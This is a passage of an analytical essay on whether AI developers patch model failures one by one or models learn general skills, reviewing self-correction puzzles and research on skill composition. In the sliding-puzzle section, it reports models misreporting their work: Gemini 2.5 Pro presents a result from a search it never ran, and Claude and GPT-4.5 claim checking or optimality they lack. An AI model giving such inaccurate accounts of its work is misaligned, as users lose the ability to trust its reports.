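An apparent fix may also be luck. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer one day and a wrong one the next. If a model gets a question right 40% of the time, a critic who sees it fail and tries again a year later has a 40% chance of finding the failure "fixed", even if the model hasn't changed. Critics rarely publish the questions that models get right, so any list of failures will probably show some apparent progress of this kind when retested.

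Asking each question many times would show whether a right or wrong answer was luck. To detect a patch, a critic could find 100 questions that a model reliably fails, publish 50 and keep the other 50 private. If the next model gets 40 of the published questions and 38 of the private ones right, special training on the published questions can't explain much of the improvement. If the model gets 40 of the published questions but only 10 of the private ones right, that training probably explains most of the improvement.

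Some people keep private tests. Sotala quotes one person who has ten logic puzzles, of which DeepSeek's model solved two and OpenAI's o3-mini solved three. Another person he quotes has a test that GPT-4.5 failed "the same way they all do". Such results are hard for anyone else to check, because publishing the questions would spoil the tests.

### The argument from whack-a-mole

The critics' argument goes roughly as follows:

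1. Models fail tasks that people find easy, while passing much harder ones.
2. Training a model on a failed task fixes that task and little else.
3. There is no end of such tasks, so developers can't train on them all.
4. Models therefore lack a general ability that people have, and more patches won't supply it.

For self-correction, the missing ability would be noticing that an answer makes no sense, whatever it is about.

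The argument depends mostly on the claim that training fixes only what it targets. If training on 1,000 tasks also improves performance on a million others, it hardly matters that developers can't train on them all. People will also keep finding new failures for a long time even if models improve at everything, so a steady supply of failures doesn't show that models fail as often as before. Suppose a service answers a billion messages a day. If one answer in 1,000 is absurd, users get a million absurd answers daily. If the rate falls to one in 100,000, they still get 10,000 a day, enough to keep new examples appearing on social media.

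### Marcus's prompts on a newer model

In January 2020, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published simple failures by OpenAI's GPT-2. When a text put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When a text said that someone grew up in Hamburg, GPT-2 continued that the person spoke fluent English. Marcus concluded that GPT-2's knowledge was superficial and unreliable, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches. After GPT-3 came out later that year, he and a co-author published new failures. In one, a person added a teaspoon of grape juice to some cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

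Scott Alexander, a blogger, gave these prompts to a newer version of GPT-3 in *My Bet* (2022). The newer model got between five and seven right out of nine that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strictly one marks them. Alexander gave it 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. The half mark was for a prompt about a lawyer with stained trousers who decides to wear a bathing suit to court. The model wrote that this would not normally be appropriate, but that the lawyer could make a persuasive case for it.

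Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's prompts by hand, and concluded that it hadn't. This check covers fresh variants but not related tasks, so it can't exclude narrow training on, say, a few hundred questions about counting objects. But Marcus's prompts included arithmetic, first aid, furniture and dry cleaning, so narrow training would have had to cover many subjects.

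Some of the failures were partly due to the prompts. The newer model continued "I grew up in Trenton. I speak fluent" with "Spanish", which Marcus would count as wrong because Trenton is in New Jersey. Alexander pointed out that Americans hardly ever tell each other, in English, that they speak fluent English. When he asked for the most likely first language of someone from Trenton, the model wrote "English". The original prompt hadn't made clear that there was a question, so the model had continued the text plausibly.

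This weakens Marcus's examples as evidence of a missing ability. It also makes Alexander's explanation less certain. He attributed most of the improvement to the newer model's size, but by 2022 OpenAI had begun fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, which probably helped the model treat such prompts as questions.

Alexander argued that if a failure disappears in the next model or two, it can't have been a sign of whatever is permanently missing. He didn't claim that this refuted Marcus's conclusion. He compared the situation to ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A critic might complain that ELIZA restarts the conversation if someone says "hello" in the middle of it. An ELIZA 2.0 could fix this and still have nothing like human intelligence.

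He also bet a reader called Vitor that within three years, image generators would stop making silly mistakes with complicated requests. He later wrote two posts about the bet, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* and *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, both listed on a wiki page about *Gary Marcus*. The first announcement was premature, as the second title suggests.

Marcus found new examples in a 2025 Apple paper on reasoning models that failed at the Tower of Hanoi, which he welcomed in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. A model that gets 99.9% of moves right and never recovers from a wrong one would finish seven discs 88% of the time, ten discs 36% of the time, and 12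 discs less than 2% of the time. So a model can go from nearly always solving the puzzle to nearly always failing as the stack grows, with no change in how well it understands the rules. This is still a failure of self-correction, since a careful player would notice an illegal move and take it back.

### Sotala's sliding puzzle

Sotala made a more careful version of the argument. The most instructive failure on his list is on a puzzle with six named pieces on a 3 × 3 grid. Each move slides one piece up, down, left or right into an adjacent empty square, and the task is to reach the target arrangement in as few moves as possible.

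| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, top row | Sun | Leaf | empty |
| Start, middle row | Bell | Snake | Star |
| Start, bottom row | empty | Flower | empty |
| Target, top row | Snake | Star | Flower |
| Target, middle row | empty | Sun | empty |
| Target, bottom row | Leaf | empty | Bell |

Sun has to go one square right and one down, a distance of two. Snake and Star are also two squares from their targets, while Leaf, Bell and Flower are three away. The total is

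2 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 15

Each move takes one piece one square, so it can reduce the total by at most one. Any solution therefore needs at least 15 moves. One solution is Bell down, Snake left, Flower right, Star up, Flower up, Bell right twice, Leaf down twice, Leaf left, Sun right, Sun down, Star left, Flower up and Snake up. This takes 15 moves, so it is the shortest possible.

Sotala gave the puzzle to five models, and all of them made illegal moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times. Its seventh move took Snake to the square Snake was already on, and Snake then disappeared from the diagram. When Sotala asked what was going on in that move, Claude noticed that the description was wrong and reworded it, but left Snake making an illegal move. The other models admitted their illegal moves when he pointed them out.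 Grok 3 then stopped, without looking for a new solution.

GPT-4.5 gave a 30-move solution as the shortest and described it as "carefully reasoned and optimized". A legal move changes one piece's distance by exactly one, so the total distance switches between odd and even with every move. The total starts at 15 and has to end at zero, which takes an odd number of moves, so GPT-4.5 had either miscounted or made an illegal move. This check needs no search, like the divisibility test for 17 × 24, but the model would have to come up with it.

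When Sotala began by asking how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Given the actual puzzle in the next message, it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution. In this case the model had the skills but didn't combine them without a hint, a problem researchers have also studied in controlled experiments.

Newer models needed less help. Commenters reported that o1 and o3 solved the puzzle by writing a breadth-first search, which lists every position reachable in one move, then in two, and so on until it reaches the target. The puzzle has only 60,480 possible positions, so a computer can search them quickly. Another model, o4-mini, also found a valid 15-move solution, but it could only cite a search as proof that this was the shortest, not the sum of the distances. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the search correctly, then reported 23 moves as the result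 of running it, though it hadn't run anything.

Choosing to write a search program is an improvement, because the model has found a reliable check on its own, but it doesn't show that the model can now keep track of the pieces. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests tracking and planning separately by giving four models a similar puzzle with eight numbered tiles and no tools. In one condition, a separate program works out which moves are legal, so the model only has to choose among them. A model that succeeds only with this program has trouble following the position, while one that fails even with it also has trouble planning.

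The puzzle's difficulty is also debatable. One commenter tried to solve it as a language model would, in text alone. The commenter repeatedly lost track of pieces, wrote "oops" each time, and eventually found the 15-move solution given above. The commenter noted that people normally erase such slips instead of writing about them, which fits the complaint that human text contains too few examples of mistakes followed by corrections. Another commenter doubted that an average person could prove that a solution is the shortest. Sotala agreed, but replied that recognising an illegal move when someone points to it takes no mathematical skill.

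### Would passing the tests count as evidence?

Sotala expected AI companies to fix the failures on his list, perhaps as soon as they read about them. He wrote that it would be "trivial" to train models on each one. He therefore said that if a future model passed every test on the list, this would provide "zero evidence" that it could handle new kinds of problems.

It seems odd to treat failing a test as strong evidence that a model lacks an ability, but passing it as no evidence that the model has it. Sotala can answer that publishing the list changes the test. His five models had presumably not trained on the sliding puzzle, so their failures were informative, but later models might have trained on it.

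Even so, "zero" seems too strong. Suppose a model without the general ability has a 60% chance of having trained on a listed task, in which case it passes. Otherwise it has a 10% chance of passing. Its overall chance is then 64%. If a model with the ability passes 95% of the time, a pass is about 1.5 times as likely from the model that has it. That is weak evidence, but it isn't nothing. On a fresh task that no developer had seen, the chances would be 95% and 10%, and a pass would be 9.5 times as likely. (These percentages are invented, but the result should be similar for any reasonable ones.)

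A commenter made a more serious objection, that people have so often been wrong about what the next language models would be unable to do that anyone making a similar claim should be cautious. Sotala replied that people like Marcus claim models will never manage particular tasks, whereas he claimed that models would go on showing puzzling weaknesses in important tasks they hadn't been explicitly trained for. His claim is harder to refute, because someone can always find another weakness. The commenter suggested measuring how well models do on randomly generated tests, which they couldn't have seen before, so that Sotala's claim would become a prediction about their failure rate.

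Sotala predicted that models would improve at mathematics and programming "while failing to produce much in the way of novel results" or to generalise outside such fields. AI systems have since proved famous open conjectures, so he was wrong about novel results, at least in mathematics. The agents' trouble with open-ended research suggests that his prediction about other fields has held up better.

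He also changed his mind about reasoning models. In the original post he was about 70% confident that they wouldn't change the overall picture, because longer reasoning doesn't help a model that is going in the wrong direction or taking illegal steps. After a discussion in the comments, he cut this to 30% at most. While writing a reply, he noticed himself thinking "let me consider this from an opposite angle", and realised that models could learn general moves like this. For example, a model might repeatedly check whether anything it has written is strange or contradicts something earlier. He thought this could catch most of the failures in his list, since models could often recognise a mistake once he mentioned it.

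This connects Sotala's argument to the dispute about self-correction. A single habit of checking would catch a character touching an item in her pocket after leaving it in a jacket in the closet, a toddler who thinks like a seven-year-old, and a "fixed" program that still contains the function the model said it had removed. None of these errors would need its own training data. The habit's success depends on how well models detect their own errors when nobody has mentioned them, and they have done this poorly in many experiments.

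Later comments on his post report mixed results. Someone had repeatedly beaten o1 at tic-tac-toe with the same trick. GPT-5 also lost to it, but its reasoning version blocked the trick and won. In single games of chess, however, o4-mini allowed checkmate within six moves, while the older GPT-4o made 24 fairly good moves before it lost track of the board. Sotala had seen no clear difference in fiction when he turned on Claude's reasoning mode.

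Sotala quotes a 2024 study in which Xie and colleagues fine-tuned models on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models solved the training puzzles almost perfectly but struggled with slightly altered versions, as we would expect if training fixed only individual failures. But the training also consistently improved their results on puzzles they hadn't seen, so the models had learned some reasoning as well as memorising a lot. Reinforcement learning on mathematics also improves results in other subjects, which is further evidence against the claim that training fixes only its target.

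### Human feedback as patching

RLHF, too, can look like a way of patching models one prompt at a time, because people compare responses to only a sample of prompts. Leaving out the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, training tries to increase

J = Σ D(x) × R(x)

where D(x) is the share of prompt x in the sample and R(x) is the average reward that the model's responses to it receive. If a prompt isn't in the sample, D(x) is zero, and a terrible response to it doesn't lower J at all. The model can then improve on that prompt only if something it learned from other prompts carries over.

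Rare failures are quite likely to be missing. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a 2022 model that showed how well RLHF could work, used about 31,000 prompts in its reinforcement learning stage. If a type of failure affects one prompt in 100,000, the chance that a random sample of this size contains no example is

(1 − 0.00001)^31,000 ≈ 73%

Even when an example is in the sample, a rater has to notice the mistake. If the rater prefers a wrong answer because it is persuasive, training makes such answers more common.

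But InstructGPT also showed that training can carry over to tasks it barely covered. More than 96% of its fine-tuning data was in English, and very little concerned programming, yet the model became better at following instructions in other languages and answering questions about code. OpenAI's evidence was a set of selected examples rather than a measured success rate, and the model sometimes answered in English when asked a question in another language.

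The same model did badly on questions based on a false assumption. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave reasons. OpenAI suspected that the training data contained too few questions of this kind and that the model didn't generalise well to them.

The difference may arise because GPT-3 could already read French and code, and only had to learn to do what the user asked. To reject the question about socks, the model would have to learn to doubt the user instead. If this is right, training on instructions spreads easily to other subjects the model knows, but it doesn't produce a habit of looking for mistakes unless some of the examples reward that.

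### Two bugs that take turns

Patching can also happen within one conversation. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described a common experience with programming assistants in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A user tells the model about a bug, and the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the model apologises again and brings back the first, and the cycle can repeat.

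Each fix deals with the latest complaint, and the model apparently doesn't check whether the earlier fix still works. Programmers guard against this with regression tests, which they rerun after every change. Giving the model a test for each bug and requiring it to run both would show what is going wrong. If the model stops alternating between the two bugs, it could repair the program but had neglected to check it. If it continues, it can't find a version free of both bugs, and better checking would only reveal this sooner.

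Sutskever didn't say which models did this or how often, so his example illustrates the problem but doesn't measure it. He offered two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded, or developers may choose training tasks that resemble the benchmarks they want to score well on. The second would amount to patching failures one benchmark at a time instead of one question at a time. Combined with poor generalisation, it would produce models that do well on tests but make strange mistakes in ordinary use.

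Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models are like the first. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever replied that such people have "it". The analogy illustrates the ability that models lack but doesn't explain where it comes from.

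### Patel on training skill by skill

Patel made a similar argument about jobs in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. AI companies were paying other firms to build training tasks that teach models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this effort would be pointless if models were about to learn on the job as people do, and that if they weren't, AI that could do everything people do was not close.

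Patel's best example came from a dinner with a biologist, whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and tomorrow the biologist will have some other small task. People are useful because nobody has to build a training programme for every part of their job.

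A commenter replied that AI systems could eventually do the patching themselves. Thousands of copies at work would report what they were bad at, and others would build training tasks and update the model. Even if each skill took 1,000 times as much data as a person needs, the system as a whole could learn new jobs faster than people do. Whether models can correct themselves in general would then matter less in practice. The commenter accepted that this wouldn't work for everything, because a system learning to win a war this way would have to fight 1,000 wars.

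In November 2026, Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. Progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason he changed his mind. In 2023, models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025, they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

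Patel still thinks that models are held back because they lack a general ability to learn. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, published later that month, he described GPT-6 as narrow too, since it "can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor". But he now expects AI systems to find the missing methods themselves, because AI research, like mathematics, has many results that a computer can check. A year earlier he had called this "super implausible", because he thought a system without a child's ability to learn was unlikely to discover how learning works.

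Patel's new argument is that a narrow skill can have general results. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve translation, but it also worked for many other things. He also points out that GPT-6 is much better than GPT-3 at nearly everything, which would be hard to explain if developers had only been fixing failures one at a time.

One critic objected that the hard part is choosing what to measure, because a system that pursues a poor measure will find ways to score well without becoming more capable. Patel suggested several measures, including how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen. It would be hard to raise that score by patching individual failures, as long as every test used a new game. But a model that learned games quickly might still be bad at editing video.

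## Combining learned skills in chain-of-thought experiments

A model that can't edit video may already have many of the skills editing requires, such as finding a repeated sentence in a transcript or calculating a clip's length. Similarly, Claude had the skills to solve Sotala's sliding puzzle but combined them only after a hint.

Combining skills matters for self-correction because a model must solve a problem and then apply a check to its answer. Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and ten kinds of check, such as substituting an answer back into an equation or comparing a total with its parts. A model that can combine skills it learned separately needs to be taught only those 110 skills. If it needs examples of every pairing instead, developers must teach it up to 1,000 combinations, and the critics who call this whack-a-mole are largely right.

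### Two functions on a string

Let f be a function that deletes any character identical to the one before it, and let g put « and » around every character. When a problem uses both, the order matters. To compute g(f("aab")), a model first deletes the extra "a" to get "ab", then adds the marks to get "«a»«b»". To compute f(g("aab")), it first adds the marks to get "«a»«a»«b»". No two neighbouring characters are then identical, so f leaves the string unchanged.

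Suppose developers train a model on f and g separately until it gets each right 90% of the time, then test it on f(g(x)). If the model can combine them and its errors are independent, it should get 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% right. With three such functions, it should get about 73%. A much lower score means that something besides these errors is lowering it. The model may apply only one of the functions, apply them in the wrong order, or do worse at f when the string is full of marks that were absent from its training on f.

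A chain of thought should help a model compute f(g(x)), because the model can write down g(x) and then apply f to it. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) tested a similar case with facts in *The Two-Hop Curse*. They fine-tuned models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts about people, then asked questions that needed two of them, such as where someone's spouse was born. When the two facts had appeared in separate training documents, the models could combine them in a chain of thought but did no better than chance without one.

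### Early evidence of matching fragments

Writing out the steps wasn't always enough. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) described multiplication as a computation graph, in which each number is a point with arrows leading to it from the numbers used to calculate it. For 7 × 49, arrows run from 7 and 9 to their product, 63, which gives the final digit 3 and a carry of 6. Arrows also run from 7 and 4 to 28. Adding the carry to 28 gives 34, and writing 34 before the 3 gives 343. Larger problems have wider and deeper graphs but use the same few operations.

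Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. GPT-3, fine-tuned on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, was almost perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training on solutions with every step written out gave the same result, and continuing either kind of training for much longer didn't help with the larger problems.

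To see how the model solved the problems it got right, Dziri and colleagues searched the training data for intermediate results from each test problem, along with the full calculation leading to each result. These matches were much more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. The researchers concluded that models match fragments they have seen instead of learning a general procedure. The evidence is only a correlation, and problems with familiar fragments may be easier for other reasons. But the written steps can't fully explain the model's success, because 82.3% of its right answers to unfamiliar four-digit by two-digit problems came with at least one mistake in the steps. This resembles the silent recovery that Phan and colleagues later found in reasoning models.

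Dziri and colleagues also argued that failure on long problems was close to inevitable. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong result turns back into the right one with probability at most c. The chance that the result is still right after n steps then has an upper bound that falls towards

c / (c + ε)

This is the formula for the share of steps on track in the two-state model of error compounding, with c as the recovery rate. The researchers take c to be much smaller than ε because they count only lucky recoveries, where a step applied to a wrong number happens to give the right one. That is reasonable for a model that never rechecks its work, but c could be large for a model that does. The argument therefore already assumes that models don't correct their own errors.

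### How many examples a combination needs

Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024), in *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, asked how much extra data a model needs to learn a combination when it has enough to learn all the parts. They considered four possibilities:

- a small, fixed number of examples
- fewer than it needs for the hardest part
- fewer than it needs for all the parts together
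- more than it needs for all the parts together

On all four tasks tested, including multiplication, the results best fit the hypothesis that a model needs more data to learn to combine the parts of a task than to learn every part from scratch. In another of the tasks, the model hops between words, each time looking for a word whose first two characters match the last two of the current one, and writes down the right-hand neighbour of each word it lands on. The parts include copying a list of words and following the hops. A model with 150 million weights, trained from scratch, needed about a million examples to learn the full task, roughly ten times as many as it needed for all the parts. Training it on the parts as well gave no significant benefit. By contrast, a simple search program that was given the parts already working learned the full task from one example.

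The researchers used a strict standard, counting a task as learned only when accuracy was almost perfect, and the models were small. But GPT-4 and Gemini Pro also scored zero on the hopping task when prompted with worked examples and step-by-step instructions. When GPT-4 could write and run programs, it solved about 10% of 20 sampled problems. It never tested its program on the example question it had been given, which came with the right answer. GPT-4 could write a program, run it and compare two strings, so this is a clear case of a model failing to combine solving with checking. The reasoning model o1-preview scored 70% on the hopping task when given a description of the task and asked to reason step by step.

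Examples in a prompt had similar limits. In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave models worked solutions to problems about stacking blocks. The examples helped a lot only when they closely matched the type of problem being asked, and the benefit shrank as the stacks grew taller than those in the examples.

Examples of the separate skills can even make a model worse at combining them. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on tasks such as replacing two words with their opposites and then swapping them, so that "Eager Proud" becomes "Humble Listless". Each prompt contained some examples of the separate operations and some of the two combined. More combined examples raised accuracy, but when the number of examples of each separate operation rose from two to 30, the average accuracy of Llama-13B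 fell by 7.5%. The models often performed just one of the operations, and did so more often when they saw more examples of it. Rewriting the examples to show which step each one belonged to improved accuracy, so the models had apparently struggled to work out how the operations fitted together.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained models to write out steps for transforming strings of letters. Accuracy was almost perfect on combinations in the training data and collapsed on new ones. A little fine-tuning on the new combinations restored it, which the researchers regarded as a patch. The models were very small and trained from scratch without ordinary text, so they had no earlier training in combining anything, and their failure is weak evidence about large pretrained models. But larger models can fail in much the same way when trained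 only on the separate parts.

### Practising combinations instead of parts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, ran the string experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with ordinary pretraining. They wrote 25 functions, including the f and g above, and gave them meaningless names so that the names wouldn't reveal what the functions did. After teaching the model all 25, they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train one copy on single functions and another on pairs, rewarding only correct final answers. The tests used functions left out of the reinforcement learning.

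The copy of the model trained on single functions reached about 90% accuracy on them. Its accuracy was below 25% on pairs, where perfect combination would give 81%, and close to zero on longer chains. Training on pairs raised accuracy from 5% to about 30% on chains of three and from 1% to 15% on chains of four, although the model had never been trained on chains of either length. These results were still far below the 73% and 66% that perfect combination would give, but the model now ignored or misread the structure of a problem much less often, and 55% of its remaining failures were errors in single functions.

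*OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematics problems from a few months earlier, was less encouraging. It reports that models trained by reinforcement learning on separate skills often scored above 69% on each, yet mostly failed problems that needed two of them together. Yuan and colleagues think this was because the training never rewarded combining skills, and their own single-function results support this explanation.

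Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, compared the two kinds of practice from the same starting point. They used similar string functions but also varied how results passed between them, so that a later function might need the output of two earlier ones. After fine-tuning on worked solutions to three-step problems, their model got 4.8% of new four-step problems right. Reinforcement learning on single steps raised this to 14.8%, and the same amount of reinforcement learning on three-step problems raised it to 42.6%.

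He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found the same pattern with the lists and trees that programmers use to store data. A single operation might insert 4 at position 2 of the list 1, 2, 3, counting positions from zero, to give 1, 2, 4, 3. A combined task might then delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, to give 2, 5, 4, 3. Training on single operations did little to improve performance on combined tasks, but training on combined tasks improved performance on both. The result held for three models from different families when the tasks mixed insertions with deletions.

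The gap was widest on problems that split into branches and later merge the results. All the models, including the untrained one, performed the single operations in these problems almost perfectly. But as the combined tasks got larger, the accuracy of the model trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero. Training on combined tasks helped a great deal, though accuracy still dropped sharply with size.

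### Why skill at the parts doesn't carry over

He, Li and colleagues explain this with a bound. Let ε be a model's error rate on single operations, measured on the kind of problem it practised. Its chance of failing a combined task of T steps is then at most

C × ε

where C depends on how well the practice problems cover the situations that come up in the combined task. C is never smaller than T, provided the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. It is much larger if the combined task often produces a situation that was rare in practice.

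For example, suppose that one practice problem in 1,000 involves inserting an item into an empty list, and the model always gets it wrong. Its error rate in practice is only 0.1%, so it would seem to have mastered the operation. But if each step of a combined task has a one-in-ten chance of involving an empty list, the model will fail about 65% of ten-step tasks, because only 0.9^10 ≈ 35% of them will avoid empty lists.

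Problems with branches can be harder, because the model has to choose between several available steps. Practice on single operations never involves that choice, so even a perfect score on them doesn't guarantee success on branching problems. Success on combined tasks is better evidence of skill at single steps. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the final answer, a model that usually gets combined tasks right must usually get the first step right too.

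The same problem probably affects self-checking. A model may be very good at checking solutions like those in its training data but bad at checking its own, because its mistakes lead to situations that were rare in that data. The probe in Ye's study likewise missed many more premature steps when the model had chosen them itself.

### Imitation and reward

Models learn to combine skills much better by practising for a reward (reinforcement learning) than by imitating correct solutions. When Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their model on correct solutions to the same pairs of functions, accuracy on triples rose by less than one percentage point. Kong and colleagues found that a model trained by imitation scored 83% on three-step combinations from the training data and 22% on new ones. Reinforcement learning then raised these scores to 98% and 55%. On new combinations of two to eight functions,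 reinforcement learning beat imitation alone by 40.3 points on average.

Kong's group suggests that a model trained by imitation doesn't learn to separate the steps of a solution. If every example has a single standard solution, certain steps always appear together, and the model can learn the whole sequence as a unit. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts vary, so some use a step in an unusual place, and the reward indicates whether it worked there.

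A model trained by imitation can answer some kinds of new question much better than others. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on questions about invented people. A question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember the partner from its training. After learning to imitate answers to such questions, the model was 90% accurate when the chain of relationships was one from the training data, and 76% accurate when familiar relationships came in an unfamiliar order. Its accuracy fell to 18% only when the question involved a relationship that no training question had asked about.

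### What the model needs beforehand

Cheng and colleagues also tried teaching the two skills separately, using some questions that needed only remembered facts and others that needed only facts in the prompt. Accuracy on combined questions, which needed both skills, was only 24% to 35%. Reinforcement learning on a fairly small set of combined questions nearly doubled accuracy at every level of novelty. Models that had learned only one of the skills did not generalize well after the same training. Models that had first imitated a small number of combined answers gained very little from it, even though they started with similar scores.

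So learning the separate skills first can work very well, as long as the model later practises combining them. This is consistent with the results of He, Li and colleagues, because the models they trained only on single operations never practised combining them.

The findings on the imitation stage conflict, however. Kong and colleagues found that worked solutions to combined problems prepared a model better than solutions to single steps, whereas Cheng's group found that combined questions prepared it worse. One possible reason is that Kong's group generated ten solutions per problem and kept all the correct ones, while Cheng's questions came with a fixed path to the answer that a model could memorize. Both groups found that the model has to know all the parts. When Kong's group left four of the functions out of the imitation stage, accuracy on new three-step combinations after reinforcement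 learning was 36% instead of 55%.

*Select and Improve* (2026) tested a model on chains of problems in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. The model could already solve the individual problems, but reinforcement learning on chains of three to five produced no improvement. The same training worked well when the earlier imitation stage had included some chains of two. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan's results, where the model had seen no combinations before reinforcement learning.

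The length of the first chains could explain the difference. Suppose an untrained model passes a result correctly from one problem to the next only one time in 20. It will then manage a chain of two about 5% of the time, which is enough for reinforcement learning to reward. A chain of five needs four such hand-overs, and the model will manage all four about once in 160,000 attempts. Training that starts with long chains may therefore never get going. Yuan's model started with pairs. (The one in 20 is an invented figure, and neither paper tests this explanation.)

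The table sets out what each model practised.

| Study | Learned by imitation | Practised for reward | Result on combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Single functions | Near zero on triples |
| Yuan and colleagues | Single functions | Pairs | About 30% on triples |
| Kong and colleagues | Three-step problems | Single steps | 14.8% on four steps |
| Kong and colleagues | Three-step problems | Three-step problems | 42.6% on four steps |
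| He, Li and colleagues | Nothing extra | Single operations | Little or no gain |
| He, Li and colleagues | Nothing extra | Combined tasks | Clear gain |
| Cheng and colleagues | Both skills separately | Combined questions | Accuracy nearly doubled |
| Cheng and colleagues | A few combined questions | Combined questions | Very little gain |
| *Select and Improve* | Single problems | Chains of three to five | No gain |
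| *Select and Improve* | Single problems and pairs | Chains of three to five | Large gain |

In every case with a large gain, the model had already learned the component skills and was then trained with rewards on some, but not all, combinations of them. These results fall between the two sides of the dispute, since developers have to supply examples of combining skills, but those examples don't have to cover every skill the model will later combine.

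### Longer chains, new patterns and new ideas

Repeating a known procedure to solve a longer problem is easier for a model than combining known steps in a new arrangement. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, tested the two abilities separately with Countdown, the number puzzle that Gandhi and colleagues used. They trained Qwen2.5 models by reinforcement learning on puzzles with three or four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68 to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41 to 45% of those with six.

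For the second test, the researchers removed every training puzzle that used the pattern A/B + C, including four-number versions such as A/B + C + D. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, still learned to use these patterns. It mastered the three-number pattern first and then the longer ones that contain it.

Some arrangements stayed hard, such as 8/(3 − 8/3), which makes 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8 because the bracket equals one third. A model writing from left to right has to commit to dividing 8 by something before it has written the part that makes the division useful. The smallest model was right 61% of the time when it used a pattern of this shape, dividing a single number by a combination of the other three, and 88% of the time when it divided one pair of numbers by another. Models trained by imitation learned the patterns in a different order, so the difficulty seems to come partly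 from reinforcement learning and not just from the puzzle.

This may matter for self-correction because a model also has to look ahead when it decides whether a check is worth starting. Writing a check after the answer is the easier kind of task, since everything the check depends on is already written. This is speculation, because Park and colleagues did not study checking.

*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used tasks further from the training data, in which a model writes programs to simulate moving objects. After reinforcement learning on separate skills, such as handling a rotating box and handling a moving one, the model solved 60 to 70% of tasks that combined them, compared with almost none before. This looks like an exception to the rule that models have to practise combinations. The paper attributes it to how easily programs combine, since the model can join two pieces of code without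 inventing a new line of reasoning. The model still solved almost no tasks that required a different kind of solution, such as finding the special conditions under which an object repeats its path exactly.

### Whether reinforcement learning creates the skill

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new skills or makes it use old ones more often. A common test lets the model from before the training make many attempts at each problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

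pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 512 attempts. If training raises the success rate per attempt from 1% to 90%, the trained model is far ahead when each model gets one attempt, but its lead nearly disappears when each gets 512. Several studies found that the gap closes in this way, and some researchers concluded that the training only amplifies what the model could already do.

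On combination tasks, however, Cheng's model that had learned the two skills separately stayed well behind its reward-trained version even at 512 attempts. The model that had learned by imitating combined answers caught up with its reward-trained version by 32 attempts. Cheng and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning creates a skill in the first case and amplifies an existing one in the second. Yuan and colleagues also found large gains from reinforcement learning on problems that the original model almost never solved, even in many attempts. They argue that earlier studies missed this by testing problems that the original models could already solve fairly often.

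But a lasting gap shows only that success was very rare before training. If the model had a one in 5,000 chance of being right on each attempt, even 512 attempts would produce a right answer only about 10% of the time. The model must also have succeeded sometimes, or the training would have had nothing to reward.

A result from Kong and colleagues makes this precise. Suppose a share p₀ of a model's attempts includes some useful step. Attempts with the step succeed at rate a, attempts without it succeed at rate b, and the overall success rate is P. Among successful attempts, the share with the step is then higher than p₀ by

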